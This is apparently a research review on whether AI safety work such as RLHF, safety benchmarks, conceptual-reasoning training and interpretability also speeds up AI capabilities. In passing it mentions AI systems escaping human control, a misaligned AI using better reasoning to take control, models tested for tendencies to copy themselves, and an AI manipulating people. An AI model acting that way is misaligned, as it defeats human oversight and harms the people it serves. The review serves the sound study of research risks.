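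Lab employees don't always say what suits their employers. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, both safety researchers at Anthropic, joined Hubinger in backing Coxon's criticism. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, some of them senior executives, asked the U.S. government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). This suggests that lab employees don't simply ignore the danger to protect their careers. But someone can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still be too ready to believe their own work is an exception.

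Suspicion of the labs' motives became a public campaign in November. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sale of shares to the public raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The day before, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

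More than 1,000 people have signed the statement, including Soares and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, also signed. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) links him to the e/acc movement, which wants AI to advance faster. People with such different views can't all have been objecting to capability gains from safety research. The statement criticises Anthropic's conduct, and it isn't evidence that most of this research does harm. In September, before the statement appeared, Anthropic defended itself by saying that it tests its models and has a policy on when to slow down. If the signatories are right that it has weakened its pledges, both that policy and the argument that a careful company should be at the frontier are less reassuring.

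## The case for judging each project on its own facts

Soares and his critics both judge safety research in general. Other researchers think no general verdict can be right, because the effect of a result depends on what else people know when it appears and on who uses it. A method that would do harm if published today might be useful if published five years later, and a method that helps a careful company might be dangerous if a reckless one uses it.

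### Research as a technology tree

In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), Charlie Steiner compares research to a strategy game in which players unlock technologies. Each technology has prerequisites, and players unlock it faster if they already have closely connected ones. The technology tree ends in several designs for superintelligent AI, some of which are safe and others of which would pursue goals that nobody wants. As soon as anyone unlocks a design, the most impatient researchers start building it. Humanity wins if it unlocks a safe design first.

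The game is hard because the players want different things. Some want to discover as much as possible, some want profitable products, and some want superintelligence by the shortest route, safe or not. Others share your aim but are hard to coordinate with. A player strong enough to choose the path should take a short one to a safe design that doesn't pass close to a dangerous one. Steiner advises weaker players to work out which kind of AI the field will probably build and do research that would favour safe versions of it.

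In this model, a technology is good if being given it would improve your chance of winning, given what people already know and how the other players behave. In an invented example, a safe design needs both a new training method and a theory of how AI systems form goals. Once both exist, it takes one year to build. A dangerous design needs only the training method but takes two years.

| Method ready | Theory ready | Safe design | Dangerous design |
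| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| year 6 | year 5 | year 7 | year 8 |
| year 2 | year 5 | year 6 | year 4 |
| year 2 | year 2 | year 3 | year 4 |

A project that delivers the method in year 2 instead of year 6 is a disaster if the theory is still three years away. If the theory is already finished, the same project brings a safe design four years sooner and does no harm. Soares expects the theory to be late, which is why he objects to so many projects.

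Steiner thinks other people will always want alignment research with direct applications, because getting an AI to do what you want is itself a capability. RLHF is his main example. He finds this partly reassuring, since a method clever enough to make a dangerous design work should also help with a safe one. But such a method could still make it profitable to build large systems that plan and act in the world before anyone knows how to make them safe.

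Steiner urges more caution about research that is only a step towards alignment. Someone might study robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unusual inputs, because their plan for alignment depends on it. But other people can use the results to make AI work in new settings and ignore the rest of the plan. Steiner worries mainly about results that help unlock entirely new abilities, and isn't very worried about making existing products 5% better.

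Steiner also disputes the argument that safety researchers are too small a part of the crowd working on AI to advance capabilities much. By his rough count, 300,000 people work on AI and 300 on alignment. But only about 50 papers at ICML 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, dealt with robustness in deep learning, so one good paper is a noticeable share of that work. Most of those papers were about present-day products. Alignment researchers pick problems that matter for much more powerful AI, so their results are also more useful for building it. Steiner guesses that the effective crowd is about ten.

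A tenth of the relevant work on robustness is much less than a tenth of AI progress, and it matters a great deal only if a lack of robustness is what holds back a dangerous design. Most projects may have almost no effect on timing while a few have a large one, so Steiner could be right even if safety researchers as a whole speed up AI by less than 1%.

Steiner suggests that before starting a project, researchers ask whether other people would like to use the result, and how they could use it for something unrelated to alignment. He recommends listing the technologies it might unlock and writing short stories about its intended and unintended uses. He rejects doing nothing, but he thinks researchers should sometimes drop a project because of its side effects, even if it seems safe and worthwhile until they look a few steps ahead.

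Looking ahead is hard when people disagree about which technologies are dangerous. One commenter on Steiner's post asked whether the model could handle such disagreement. The reply was that there is no complete solution, and that you should consider other people's views but sometimes go ahead anyway. An example of a claim people could disagree about comes from the forum discussion *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*. One participant argues that ordinary capabilities work now helps alignment, because Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 is much more useful for alignment experiments than Opus 4.1. This assumes that models will stay about as aligned as they are now. Someone who doubts that would call the same work a step towards a dangerous design. Drawing the tree won't settle the argument, but it may help the two sides find the step they disagree about.

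### Who will use the result

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself. An AI that obeys its user can help that user write the code for an unsafe AGI. Interpretability tools help developers understand their models and so build the next ones faster. A truthful AI will give true answers to someone who is building something dangerous.

Critch thinks that advances in safety almost always bring AGI closer, because companies quickly use them to release products and improve their own tools. He doesn't conclude that these advances are harmful. Faster progress could even make people safer, for example if a long delay would let so much computing power build up that AGI could suddenly draw on all of it once invented. He wants technical researchers to think through who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them.

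Alignment methods can also be used for political censorship. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, write that China's internet regulator reportedly requires AI companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are "safe". Companies must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Training a model to refuse these political prompts uses the same techniques as training it to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Ball and Hackemann consider alignment research necessary to prevent serious harm and don't want it to stop, but they want researchers to consider deliberate misuse of their methods as well as accidental failure.

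The danger of misuse grows with the power of the system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a dictator can't carry out a plan with an AGI that ignores instructions, an obstacle that alignment removes. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that this isn't inevitable, so researchers have to examine each technique separately.

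Safety research can leave society worse off, even when the developer means well. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for release to benefit society. Suppose a release would earn the developer $10 billion and bring its customers another $20 billion in benefits, but an accident would cost $1 trillion, of which the developer would pay a tenth. If the chance of an accident is 20%, the developer expects to lose $20 billion from accidents and doesn't release the system. Safety research then cuts the chance to 5%. The developer's expected loss falls to $5 billion, so it releases the system, and society takes on an expected loss of $50 billion for benefits of $30 billion. If the research had cut the chance to 2%, the release would have been worthwhile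 for society as well as the developer. The smaller improvement would also have done no harm if a regulator had been able to block the release.

Critch's question is easier to answer for an employee of a frontier lab, who knows who will use a result first and can watch what happens. Someone who publishes has to consider everyone able to use the result, including people who don't yet work in the field.

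### Rules for choosing projects

Few researchers can draw a whole technology tree for each project, so several people have proposed simpler rules. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a forum post, recommends comparing how much a project improves the chance of success with how much it shortens the time available. The post rejects the argument over whether RLHF is "really" alignment or capabilities, because it is both. It criticizes RLHF for helping a lot with the alignment that companies need to sell a product but not much with the alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. It also warns that people who join a lab to work on alignment tend to look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for something they can just about defend to their friends.

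Guest and colleagues similarly propose that governments and charities favour projects that reduce large-scale risks the most relative to how much more useful they make AI, since companies will pay for usefulness anyway. A funder with a small budget can stick to projects with the best ratios, but one with more money will have to accept lower ratios. Guest and colleagues suggest research on honesty, on detecting unusual behaviour, and on "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately give a dangerous flaw to study it. Some of their reviewers disagreed with these examples.

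The ratio of safety progress to capability progress can rank projects, but it can't show whether the best one is worth doing. A discussion of the post links to a proposal for comparing progress with the amount of research still to be done. Suppose the field needs 100 more units of safety progress to make AGI safe but only 20 more units of capability progress to build it. A project that yields two units of safety and one of capability completes 2% of the remaining safety work and 5% of the remaining capability work, so safety falls further behind despite the two-to-one ratio. With those figures, a project needs a ratio of at least five to one to prevent that.

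Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a 15-question questionnaire for researchers to fill out about their own papers. The first eight questions cover how the work might reduce the risk of catastrophe and whether it is likely to last. The next six cover the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last leaves room for doubts. Some questions require a written answer, including one in which authors must describe a way their work could speed up capabilities or bring catastrophe closer. Others are boxes to tick if a warning sign applies. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer is decisive.

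They filled in the questionnaire for adversarial training, a method that makes image-recognition systems harder to fool by training them on images altered to cause mistakes. For contrast, this table gives answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's model trained with RLHF, based on what OpenAI found.

| Warning sign | Adversarial training | InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The method costs general ability or economic value | yes: lower accuracy on ordinary images, more expensive training | hardly: small losses on academic tests, a much better product |
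| It advances tasks that capabilities researchers already work on | no | yes: answering questions and summarising text, for example |
| It serves general goals | no | yes: the questionnaire's own list includes helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions |
| The skill goes with general intelligence in people | no | probably |
| Safety improves along with other capabilities | no | yes |

Adversarial training passes all of the questionnaire's tests of the balance between safety and capabilities, while InstructGPT fails nearly all of them. A cautious researcher who used the questionnaire in 2021 would have looked for another project, or tried to separate honesty from helpfulness. But companies lose something by using adversarial training, which is the one warning sign that InstructGPT mostly avoids. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that most image-recognition systems in use don't include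 adversarial training, while every leading lab adopted RLHF. The answers also don't account for how soon someone else would have developed InstructGPT. The questionnaire therefore helps researchers notice a side effect, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to accept it.

Judging each project on its own facts also relies on researchers to judge their own work. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents a way to read and adjust what happens inside a model, argues that the method only nudges a fixed model and so doesn't broadly improve the model's capabilities. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on learning from human feedback when people have different expertise, is franker. It accepts that better reward models could make advanced systems more capable and bring catastrophe closer, but notes that it mainly demonstrates a problem and doesn't offer a general solution. Both answers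 are reasonable, but they are also what researchers who wanted to publish would write, so someone else should check them.

In 2007 a U.S. advisory board on biosecurity listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve special attention. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposes an AI equivalent for each. Research that makes a vaccine less effective corresponds to developing language models that outpace the tools for detecting AI-written text. Research that lets a pathogen infect new hosts corresponds to making models so cheap that many more people can misuse them, and creating a new pathogen corresponds to giving a model abilities that lead to new kinds of harm.

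They conclude that research on powerful generative AI belongs in biology's category of "dual use research of concern". They don't want to prohibit it, but they recommend that developers test models for deliberate abuse, have independent testers look for unintended harm, and publish the results with the model. They also want clear rules on how developers, sellers and users share responsibility when something goes wrong.

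A category that covers almost all research on language models can't help anyone choose between two projects. The translated list also describes misuse and malfunction, so it would barely apply to a safety paper whose only harm was to bring AGI closer. Another commenter on Steiner's post objects to the term "dual use" for this reason, and says the dangerous work is "gain-of-function research" that makes AI systems more likely to seek power and escape control. Grinbaum and Adomaitis still see symbolic and political value in the label, because using it would reflect a broad political awareness of how much language models affect society.

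Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing topics with little competitive value. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed, calls these "areas of mutual interest". It draws a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information because any crash hurts both. The suggested topics include risk management standards, thresholds for unacceptable danger, and ways to verify a developer's claims about its system. The 2026 edition keeps the idea and applies it to countries as well as companies.

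The list draws on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), in which Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues considered how far work in four areas might advance capabilities, help a rival, reveal secrets or create openings for sabotage. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and shared safety protocols than on shared infrastructure and tests of AI systems. For example, a way to confirm how much computing power a company used in training is unlikely to help anyone train a better model. Software for safety experiments could also speed up capabilities research, though perhaps not by much, because a lot of similar software already exists.

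This approach is a good way to find projects with few side effects, but it can't supply a whole research programme. For example, verification could help countries enforce a limit on AI development, but it wouldn't align a superintelligent system with what people want. Somebody still has to decide whether to do the alignment research that companies would also like.

### How far the comparison with biology holds

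Grinbaum and Adomaitis consider the objection that harmful organisms usually exist in nature, while people make AI systems. They reply that scientists have also made new organisms. In experiments published in 2012, researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals, creating variants that had not existed before. Other differences between the two fields matter more.

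The H5N1 work consisted of identifiable experiments, so a reviewer could ask what the scientists planned to make, how dangerous it would be and whether they could learn the same thing another way. Capability gains from safety research usually come from many small contributions. If each of 200 projects brings dangerous AI forward by one day, a reviewer could approve every one as harmless, yet together they would bring it forward by more than six months. Someone therefore has to set a limit for the whole field or a lab's whole programme, as well as reviewing projects, which weakens the analogy. The analogy is much closer for model organisms and other experiments that deliberately create a dangerous ability, because a reviewer can examine one specific thing before anyone makes it.

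A more serious difference is how the harm happens. A dangerous virus can cause a pandemic if it escapes from a laboratory or someone releases it. Better containment reduces the risk of escape, and biologists can try to estimate how often laboratories have accidents. A capability gain from safety research can do harm without an accident or misuse, by speeding up AI progress, and containing the research in a laboratory doesn't prevent that. People who disagree about whether faster progress is harmful will also disagree about what a review should prevent. Biosecurity rules are a better guide to the misuse of safety research, such as the censorship that Ball and Hackemann describe, than to its effect on the pace of AI.

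Differences in funding mostly affect who can enforce a rule. Governments pay for much of this biology research, so they can attach conditions to grants or withhold funding, as the U.S. Government did for some gain-of-function research until 2017. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that governments lack this power over large AI developers, which rely on private money, and that a rule in one country may not stop the same work in another. The risk deserves just as much review when a company funds the work, but governments would have to use laws, licences or international agreements. The ratio rule could still guide the public bodies and charities that fund AI safety.

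The benefits differ too. The H5N1 researchers defended their work as essential for public health, but critics doubted that the benefits justified the risk. A lab that improves its product through safety research earns money from it, while Guest and colleagues note that it may bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. That gives the lab a reason to overrate the safety benefit, and outside researchers a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work when they apply for grants. Commercial value also makes it more likely that a competitor will soon find the same result, so refusing to do the work gains less time. Weighing benefits against risks is still worthwhile, but people who don't profit from the project should do it, and they should give little credit for benefits a company would have paid for anyway.

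## Whether alignment methods can improve safety without improving capability

RLHF has a longer commercial record than any other alignment method, so it offers the best evidence on whether safety work speeds up AI development. It may have sped up development by drawing more capability out of existing models, by helping to create a mass market for chatbots, and by preparing labs for later training methods. People who argue about RLHF often don't distinguish between these effects, although safety researchers are more responsible for some than for others.

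### What RLHF changed in the model

Contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model can't have stored more knowledge than one 135 times its size, so its advantage must have come from how it used the knowledge it had.

The last stage of training, in which GPT-3 learned to score highly with the reward model, explains how. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the reward when GPT-3 moved away from the version that imitated the contractors. Leaving out some details, the training maximised:

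reward − β × drift

Drift measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training strikes the best possible balance, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Suppose a model answers a question well in 5% of its attempts and badly in the rest, and a good answer earns 4β more reward than a bad one. Training multiplies the odds of a good answer by e⁴, or about 55, so the model then answers well 74% of the time. If it had answered well only once in a million attempts, the same training would raise the rate to about once in 18,000.

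RLHF mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Customers value this highly because they usually see one answer, not the best of twenty. RLHF helps much less when an expert is willing to try hundreds of times, and it helps almost not at all with problems the model never solves.

### Whether RLHF sped up AI progress

The commercial effect of RLHF is harder to dismiss. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, released it in November 2022, and set off the rush of investment that critics blame on the InstructGPT research. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, answered such critics in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't get far with the harder alignment problems until they have a basic solution working, and that RLHF was such a solution. For example, anyone who wants AI to help people judge very difficult answers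 first needs a way to train a model on people's judgements.

Christiano also thought RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more later, but by then it would be even more certain that somebody else would have developed it. By the same reasoning, RLHF's safety benefit is also smaller.

Defenders of RLHF also argue that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. If nobody draws out the abilities of existing models, those abilities pile up unnoticed, and people are more surprised when someone finally does. This argument is fair for unused abilities in a finished model but weaker for investment, because money that arrives two years early pays for data centres and staff that also speed up later progress.

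Conjecture disputed both arguments, using the example of chain of thought, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A few enthusiasts knew the technique well before it became widely known, and labs only began training models to use it after that. Conjecture concluded that this delay had slowed progress drastically, so it matters whether someone publicises an idea now or leaves others to find it later. One reader asked how Conjecture knew the effect was drastic. A defender of RLHF research asked what significant gain had come from training models to use chain of thought, since such training played no part in ChatGPT or in the coding systems Codex and AlphaCode.

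That answer was good in early 2023, but it is much weaker now. Tillman (2026) thinks long chains of thought have probably sped up general AI progress. Anyone who judged the idea by the products of early 2023 would have greatly underestimated its effect, and people could make the same mistake about a safety technique that looks harmless today.

Labs now train long chains of thought mainly with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a maths or coding problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Labs can repeat this with each improved model, so successes that were once very rare can become routine. RLHF probably helped by giving labs practice in running reinforcement learning on large language models. But the case for blaming RLVR on alignment research is weak, because RLVR doesn't need human rankings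 and researchers had used reinforcement learning to train game-playing systems long before RLHF.

RLHF's main effect on progress was therefore through the market for chatbots. The size of that effect depends on how soon another company would have released an equally good chatbot. Anthropic had already trained a similar assistant, and training by imitation alone would have produced a usable one, so a delay of months is more plausible than a delay of years.

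Alignment research still overlaps with product development. In May 2026 the researcher Daniel Tan suggested that labs probably have alignment science they can never publish, because it reveals too much about how they train their models. He offered this as a possible reason why an Anthropic article on shaping the motivations of its model Claude gave so little detail.

### What safety benchmarks measure

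RLHF is only one case. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested more broadly whether more capable models also score better on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to separate the models as much as possible. This score accounted for 71% of the variation in the results. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability.

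A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. In this table, a positive figure means more capable models scored as safer.

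| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people like | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | winning users' votes against another model | 0.62 |
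| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked model capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

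MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure roughly what RLHF trains for, and scores on both correlated highly with capability. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so a developer can score well on it by building a stronger model and skipping much of the alignment work. Neither benchmark tests for hidden goals or deception. The correlations show that popularity with users is a poor measure of alignment, but they do not settle how alignment itself relates to capability.

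Whether a benchmark measures safety separately from capability can depend as much on how it is scored as on its subject. Suppose one model is 90% sure of its answers and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy, so both have a calibration error of zero. A common measure called the Brier score also penalises wrong answers, so it gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. A team that relied on the Brier score could improve a model's accuracy and believe it had improved the model's calibration.

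### What the correlations leave open

Ren and colleagues compared different models, so their figures can't show what a particular safety method does to any one of them. If five models rank in the same order on truthfulness as on capability, the correlation is 1. It stays at 1 if a new method adds ten points to every model's truthfulness and leaves capability unchanged, even though that method improves only safety. A low correlation also doesn't guarantee that a safety method will leave capability unchanged. For example, training a model to think longer about suspicious requests might help it resist jailbreaks and also make it better at mathematics.

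A high correlation between a safety property and capability is better evidence about whether the property is neglected. If truthfulness improves whenever developers build a stronger model, they will get much of it without safety research. Ren and colleagues therefore advise researchers to work on problems that will persist or grow as models improve. Sycophancy fits that advice, because the more capable models were more sycophantic, and base models showed almost the same trend. The advice assumes that properties that improve without safety research will improve soon enough.

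Later studies found a weaker link between safety and capability, though they tested different things. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models tend to take dangerous actions in areas such as hacking and copying themselves, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability using LMArena ratings, which are based on user votes. Ren and colleagues had tested ratings from the same site, then called Chatbot Arena, as a measure of alignment.

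*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives reasons to distrust any single correlation figure. One of the benchmarks it covers, R-Judge, has models decide whether records of an AI agent's behaviour are safe. A judge that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69 on a popular measure called F1, which gives no credit for recognising safe records, and five real models scored lower. The correlation between F1 scores and scores on a general knowledge test was between 0.72 and 0.82, depending on which companies' models the researchers left out. When they counted only how many safe records a model recognised, the correlation was between 0.04 and 0.32. One correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.16 as the sample grew from nine models to 20. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chat models was larger but still small.

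Safety may also not be a single quantity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability generally ranked models in a similar order, while tests of the same safety concept did not. The study doesn't treat this as proof that the tests are bad, since a concept such as fairness may have several independent parts. In the formula for net effect, S, the extra safety progress, can therefore be large on one test and close to zero on another meant to measure the same concept.

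A direct test compares a model before and after safety training. The InstructGPT study did this and found that RLHF made GPT-3 invent fewer facts but score lower on some academic tests. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than one would expect from general capability gains. Alignment methods can therefore improve some kinds of safety without a matching gain in capability, at least for faults researchers know how to test for.

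### Making AI better at safety research

In 2026 a dispute began over safety projects whose whole purpose is to improve AI capabilities. AI systems already do a growing share of research, and some safety researchers want to make them better at the parts that alignment most needs. Supporters hope to keep the capability gain narrow.

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny think that AI systems can take over safety research only if they are broadly aligned, good at AI research and good at messy conceptual questions. They consider the handover safer with less capable systems, so they suggest developing the necessary skills early, without increasing general capability much further. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai wants AI systems that understand strategy well enough to help bring about a pause in AI development. Dai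 warns that this requires aligned systems and that better strategic skill could also make things worse.

Oesterheld leads a team at Redwood Research that is trying something similar in practice. According to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for research fellowship applicants, the team wants to improve skills that are good for the future but that labs' ordinary training will barely help, or may even damage by teaching models to flatter their users. It concentrates on conceptual reasoning about questions whose answers can't be checked but on which people can still make progress by arguing.

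Models can't be trained on an answer key for philosophy because nobody has one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rating arguments instead of conclusions. Experts can often agree that a particular objection to utilitarianism is relevant and clear, even though they may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true. The dataset contains ratings of 951 critiques of short position texts.

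In one of the texts, a moral duty is supposed to follow from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The raters gave this critique almost zero because the premise only reports what someone believes, but Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 out of 1.

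The main objection to such projects came from a critic who argued in a forum post that AI systems are bad at alignment research and capabilities research for similar reasons. They handle messy concepts poorly and become unreliable when nobody can check the answer. Choosing a research direction or inventing a model design presents the same difficulty, because no experiment can test an idea before it exists. As evidence, the critic cited models that improved on unrelated maths tests after training on logic problems. The critic accepted that improving a skill as narrow as philosophy would do less to automate AI research, but doubted that this was possible without improving messy reasoning in general.

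The longest reply came from the person who made the argument about opportunity costs, probably Oesterheld. When this person suggests a dataset for improving models at philosophy, capabilities researchers often answer that it is too unlike what customers do to help much. This person also denies that training on philosophy is a good way to produce creative AI researchers. With RLVR, a lab can generate a billion attempts at a maths problem and reward the single brilliant one, because a program can recognise it. Nobody could find the brilliant one among a billion attempts at a philosophical problem, and training might reward confusion instead. Training models on AI research itself would therefore be a better way to produce creative AI researchers.

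A philosophy dataset is unlikely to be an efficient route to better AI research, but the critic only needs to claim that some of the improvement carries over to AI research. The author accepts that some probably does but argues that the effect is small, especially for moral questions, which don't reduce to predictions about the world.

### Evidence on how separate the skills are

Cooper and colleagues tested more than 40 models on how well they ranked critiques. GPT-5 had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.158 for the much older GPT-3.5 and 0.173 for random ranking. Newer and larger models generally did better, as one would expect if judging arguments depends largely on general ability.

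Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models in which one model did extra "thinking" before it answered. The thinking model did better in six pairs, worse in three and the same in one, and the differences were mostly small. The researchers' best guess is that labs train this thinking mainly on maths and code, and that the benefits don't carry over to conceptual questions. If so, the skills are partly separate. But the dispute is about whether skill at philosophy carries over to AI research, and it could do so even if skill at maths and code doesn't carry over to philosophy.

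A newer set of tests gives similarly mixed evidence. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines an enlarged version of the argument dataset with tests of whether a model's beliefs are consistent and whether it can reason about unusual decisions, such as those involving copies of itself. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. At three companies, the model that was strongest on many other benchmarks was not the company's strongest on this index, so the index measures something besides general ability. Yet scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and most of that rise came before the index existed. Labs seem to be improving conceptual reasoning anyway, which makes a special effort to improve it both less harmful and less useful.

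Cooper and colleagues reply that timing is what matters. If AI could do expert work on reducing risk before it gained its most dangerous abilities, people could use that work to prepare. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith agrees that it may be important for AI to gain philosophical ability earlier, though he expects advanced AI to develop it eventually by default. He worries more about whether an AI will be disposed to use the ability as people would want. For example, a highly capable AI will often have to decide whether a way of persuading someone counts as manipulation, in cases too complicated for a person to check. Even if it understood the philosophy perfectly, it could still manipulate people.

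The critic raises a related objection to handing alignment research over to AI. If people don't trust an AI's motives, they can't rely on its research, however clever it is, so the critic would rather work on trustworthiness directly. This objection is more serious than the one about side effects because it also threatens the benefit. The author's case depends on models staying about as aligned as they are now, so the work has to produce results before misalignment gets much worse. That makes the work urgent, but it also casts doubt on how much it can achieve.

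WX, in *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities*, worries that the reasoning that speeds up alignment research would also let a misaligned AI take control. WX wants researchers to identify kinds of reasoning that favour safe systems over unsafe ones. One respondent suggests the ability to assess whether AI development should pause, which should help whichever side is right. A critic expects labs to benefit more, because they have the best models and the most computing power to argue their own case. Both could be correct, since weighing evidence and lobbying are different skills, and training data would have to reward the first without teaching the second.

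Some safety work would gain little from better AI, whatever skills the AI had. The critic doubts that having AI systems from six months in the future would make it much easier for safety advocates to get a bill through Congress, whereas labs would find those systems very helpful. Like Soares's serial research, such work needs calendar time, so conceptual training would hurt it by speeding up AI research even slightly.

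### An experiment that could settle part of the dispute

The critic has said it would count against the objection if researchers improved a narrow skill without finding a method that also works elsewhere. Researchers could look for such a case by training three copies of the same model. The first would train on rated conceptual arguments. The second would train on the same arguments with the ratings shuffled, so that it learns the format but nothing about quality. The third would train directly on AI research tasks for the same amount of computing time. All three would then take tests of conceptual reasoning and AI research that use only new material.

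Suppose the first copy beats the second by ten points on conceptual reasoning and by half a point on AI research, while the third beats the second by ten points on AI research. Conceptual training would then have improved AI research skill a twentieth as much as direct training did, and labs would gain almost nothing from it. If the first copy instead beat the second by six points on AI research, the critic's fear would be well founded.

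*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used one part of this design. It had models rate 747 critiques from the argument dataset before and after training, using the same prompt, and compared the errors. An experiment on spillover would add the measurements on AI research.

The tests would need new critiques written by people other than Cooper and colleagues, who warn that their own long critiques are almost always strong and that those written by models are disproportionately weak. A model could therefore score well on the existing critiques by recognising the writer. The AI research tasks should also include some without a checkable answer, because that is where the critic expects the spillover. For example, experienced researchers could rank proposals for new experiments without knowing which copy wrote them. Training on one subject also seems to generalise less in small models,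 so a reassuring result from a small model would need to be repeated in larger ones.

A further test would cover the method as well as the model. Oesterheld's team planned to use its dataset to build an AI critic, and said in an update on the funding site Manifund that it was close to having one that could write high-quality forum comments. Other researchers could apply the same method to rated critiques of machine-learning plans and see whether the resulting critic helps a lab choose better experiments. If it does, the method might be harmful even if the philosophy dataset is not.

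## Whether interpretability research speeds up AI progress

Interpretability research could speed up AI progress, because someone who learns why a design works may also see how to make a cheaper or better one. This might seem less likely than with RLHF, since interpretability researchers mostly study existing models. The best-documented example began with an Anthropic study of how language models continue repeated patterns. Within a year, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had used it to design two rivals to the Transformer, the standard design for language models.

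### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

A Transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. When it predicts the next token, components called attention heads pick out relevant earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described one type, the induction head. Suppose a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later "the cat" again. An induction head finds the word that followed "cat" the first time and makes the model more likely to predict "sat" again. Olsson and colleagues, who gave safety as their motive, argued that these heads account for much of a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

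Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state-space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. But in 2022 state-space models were clearly worse than Transformers at predicting language.

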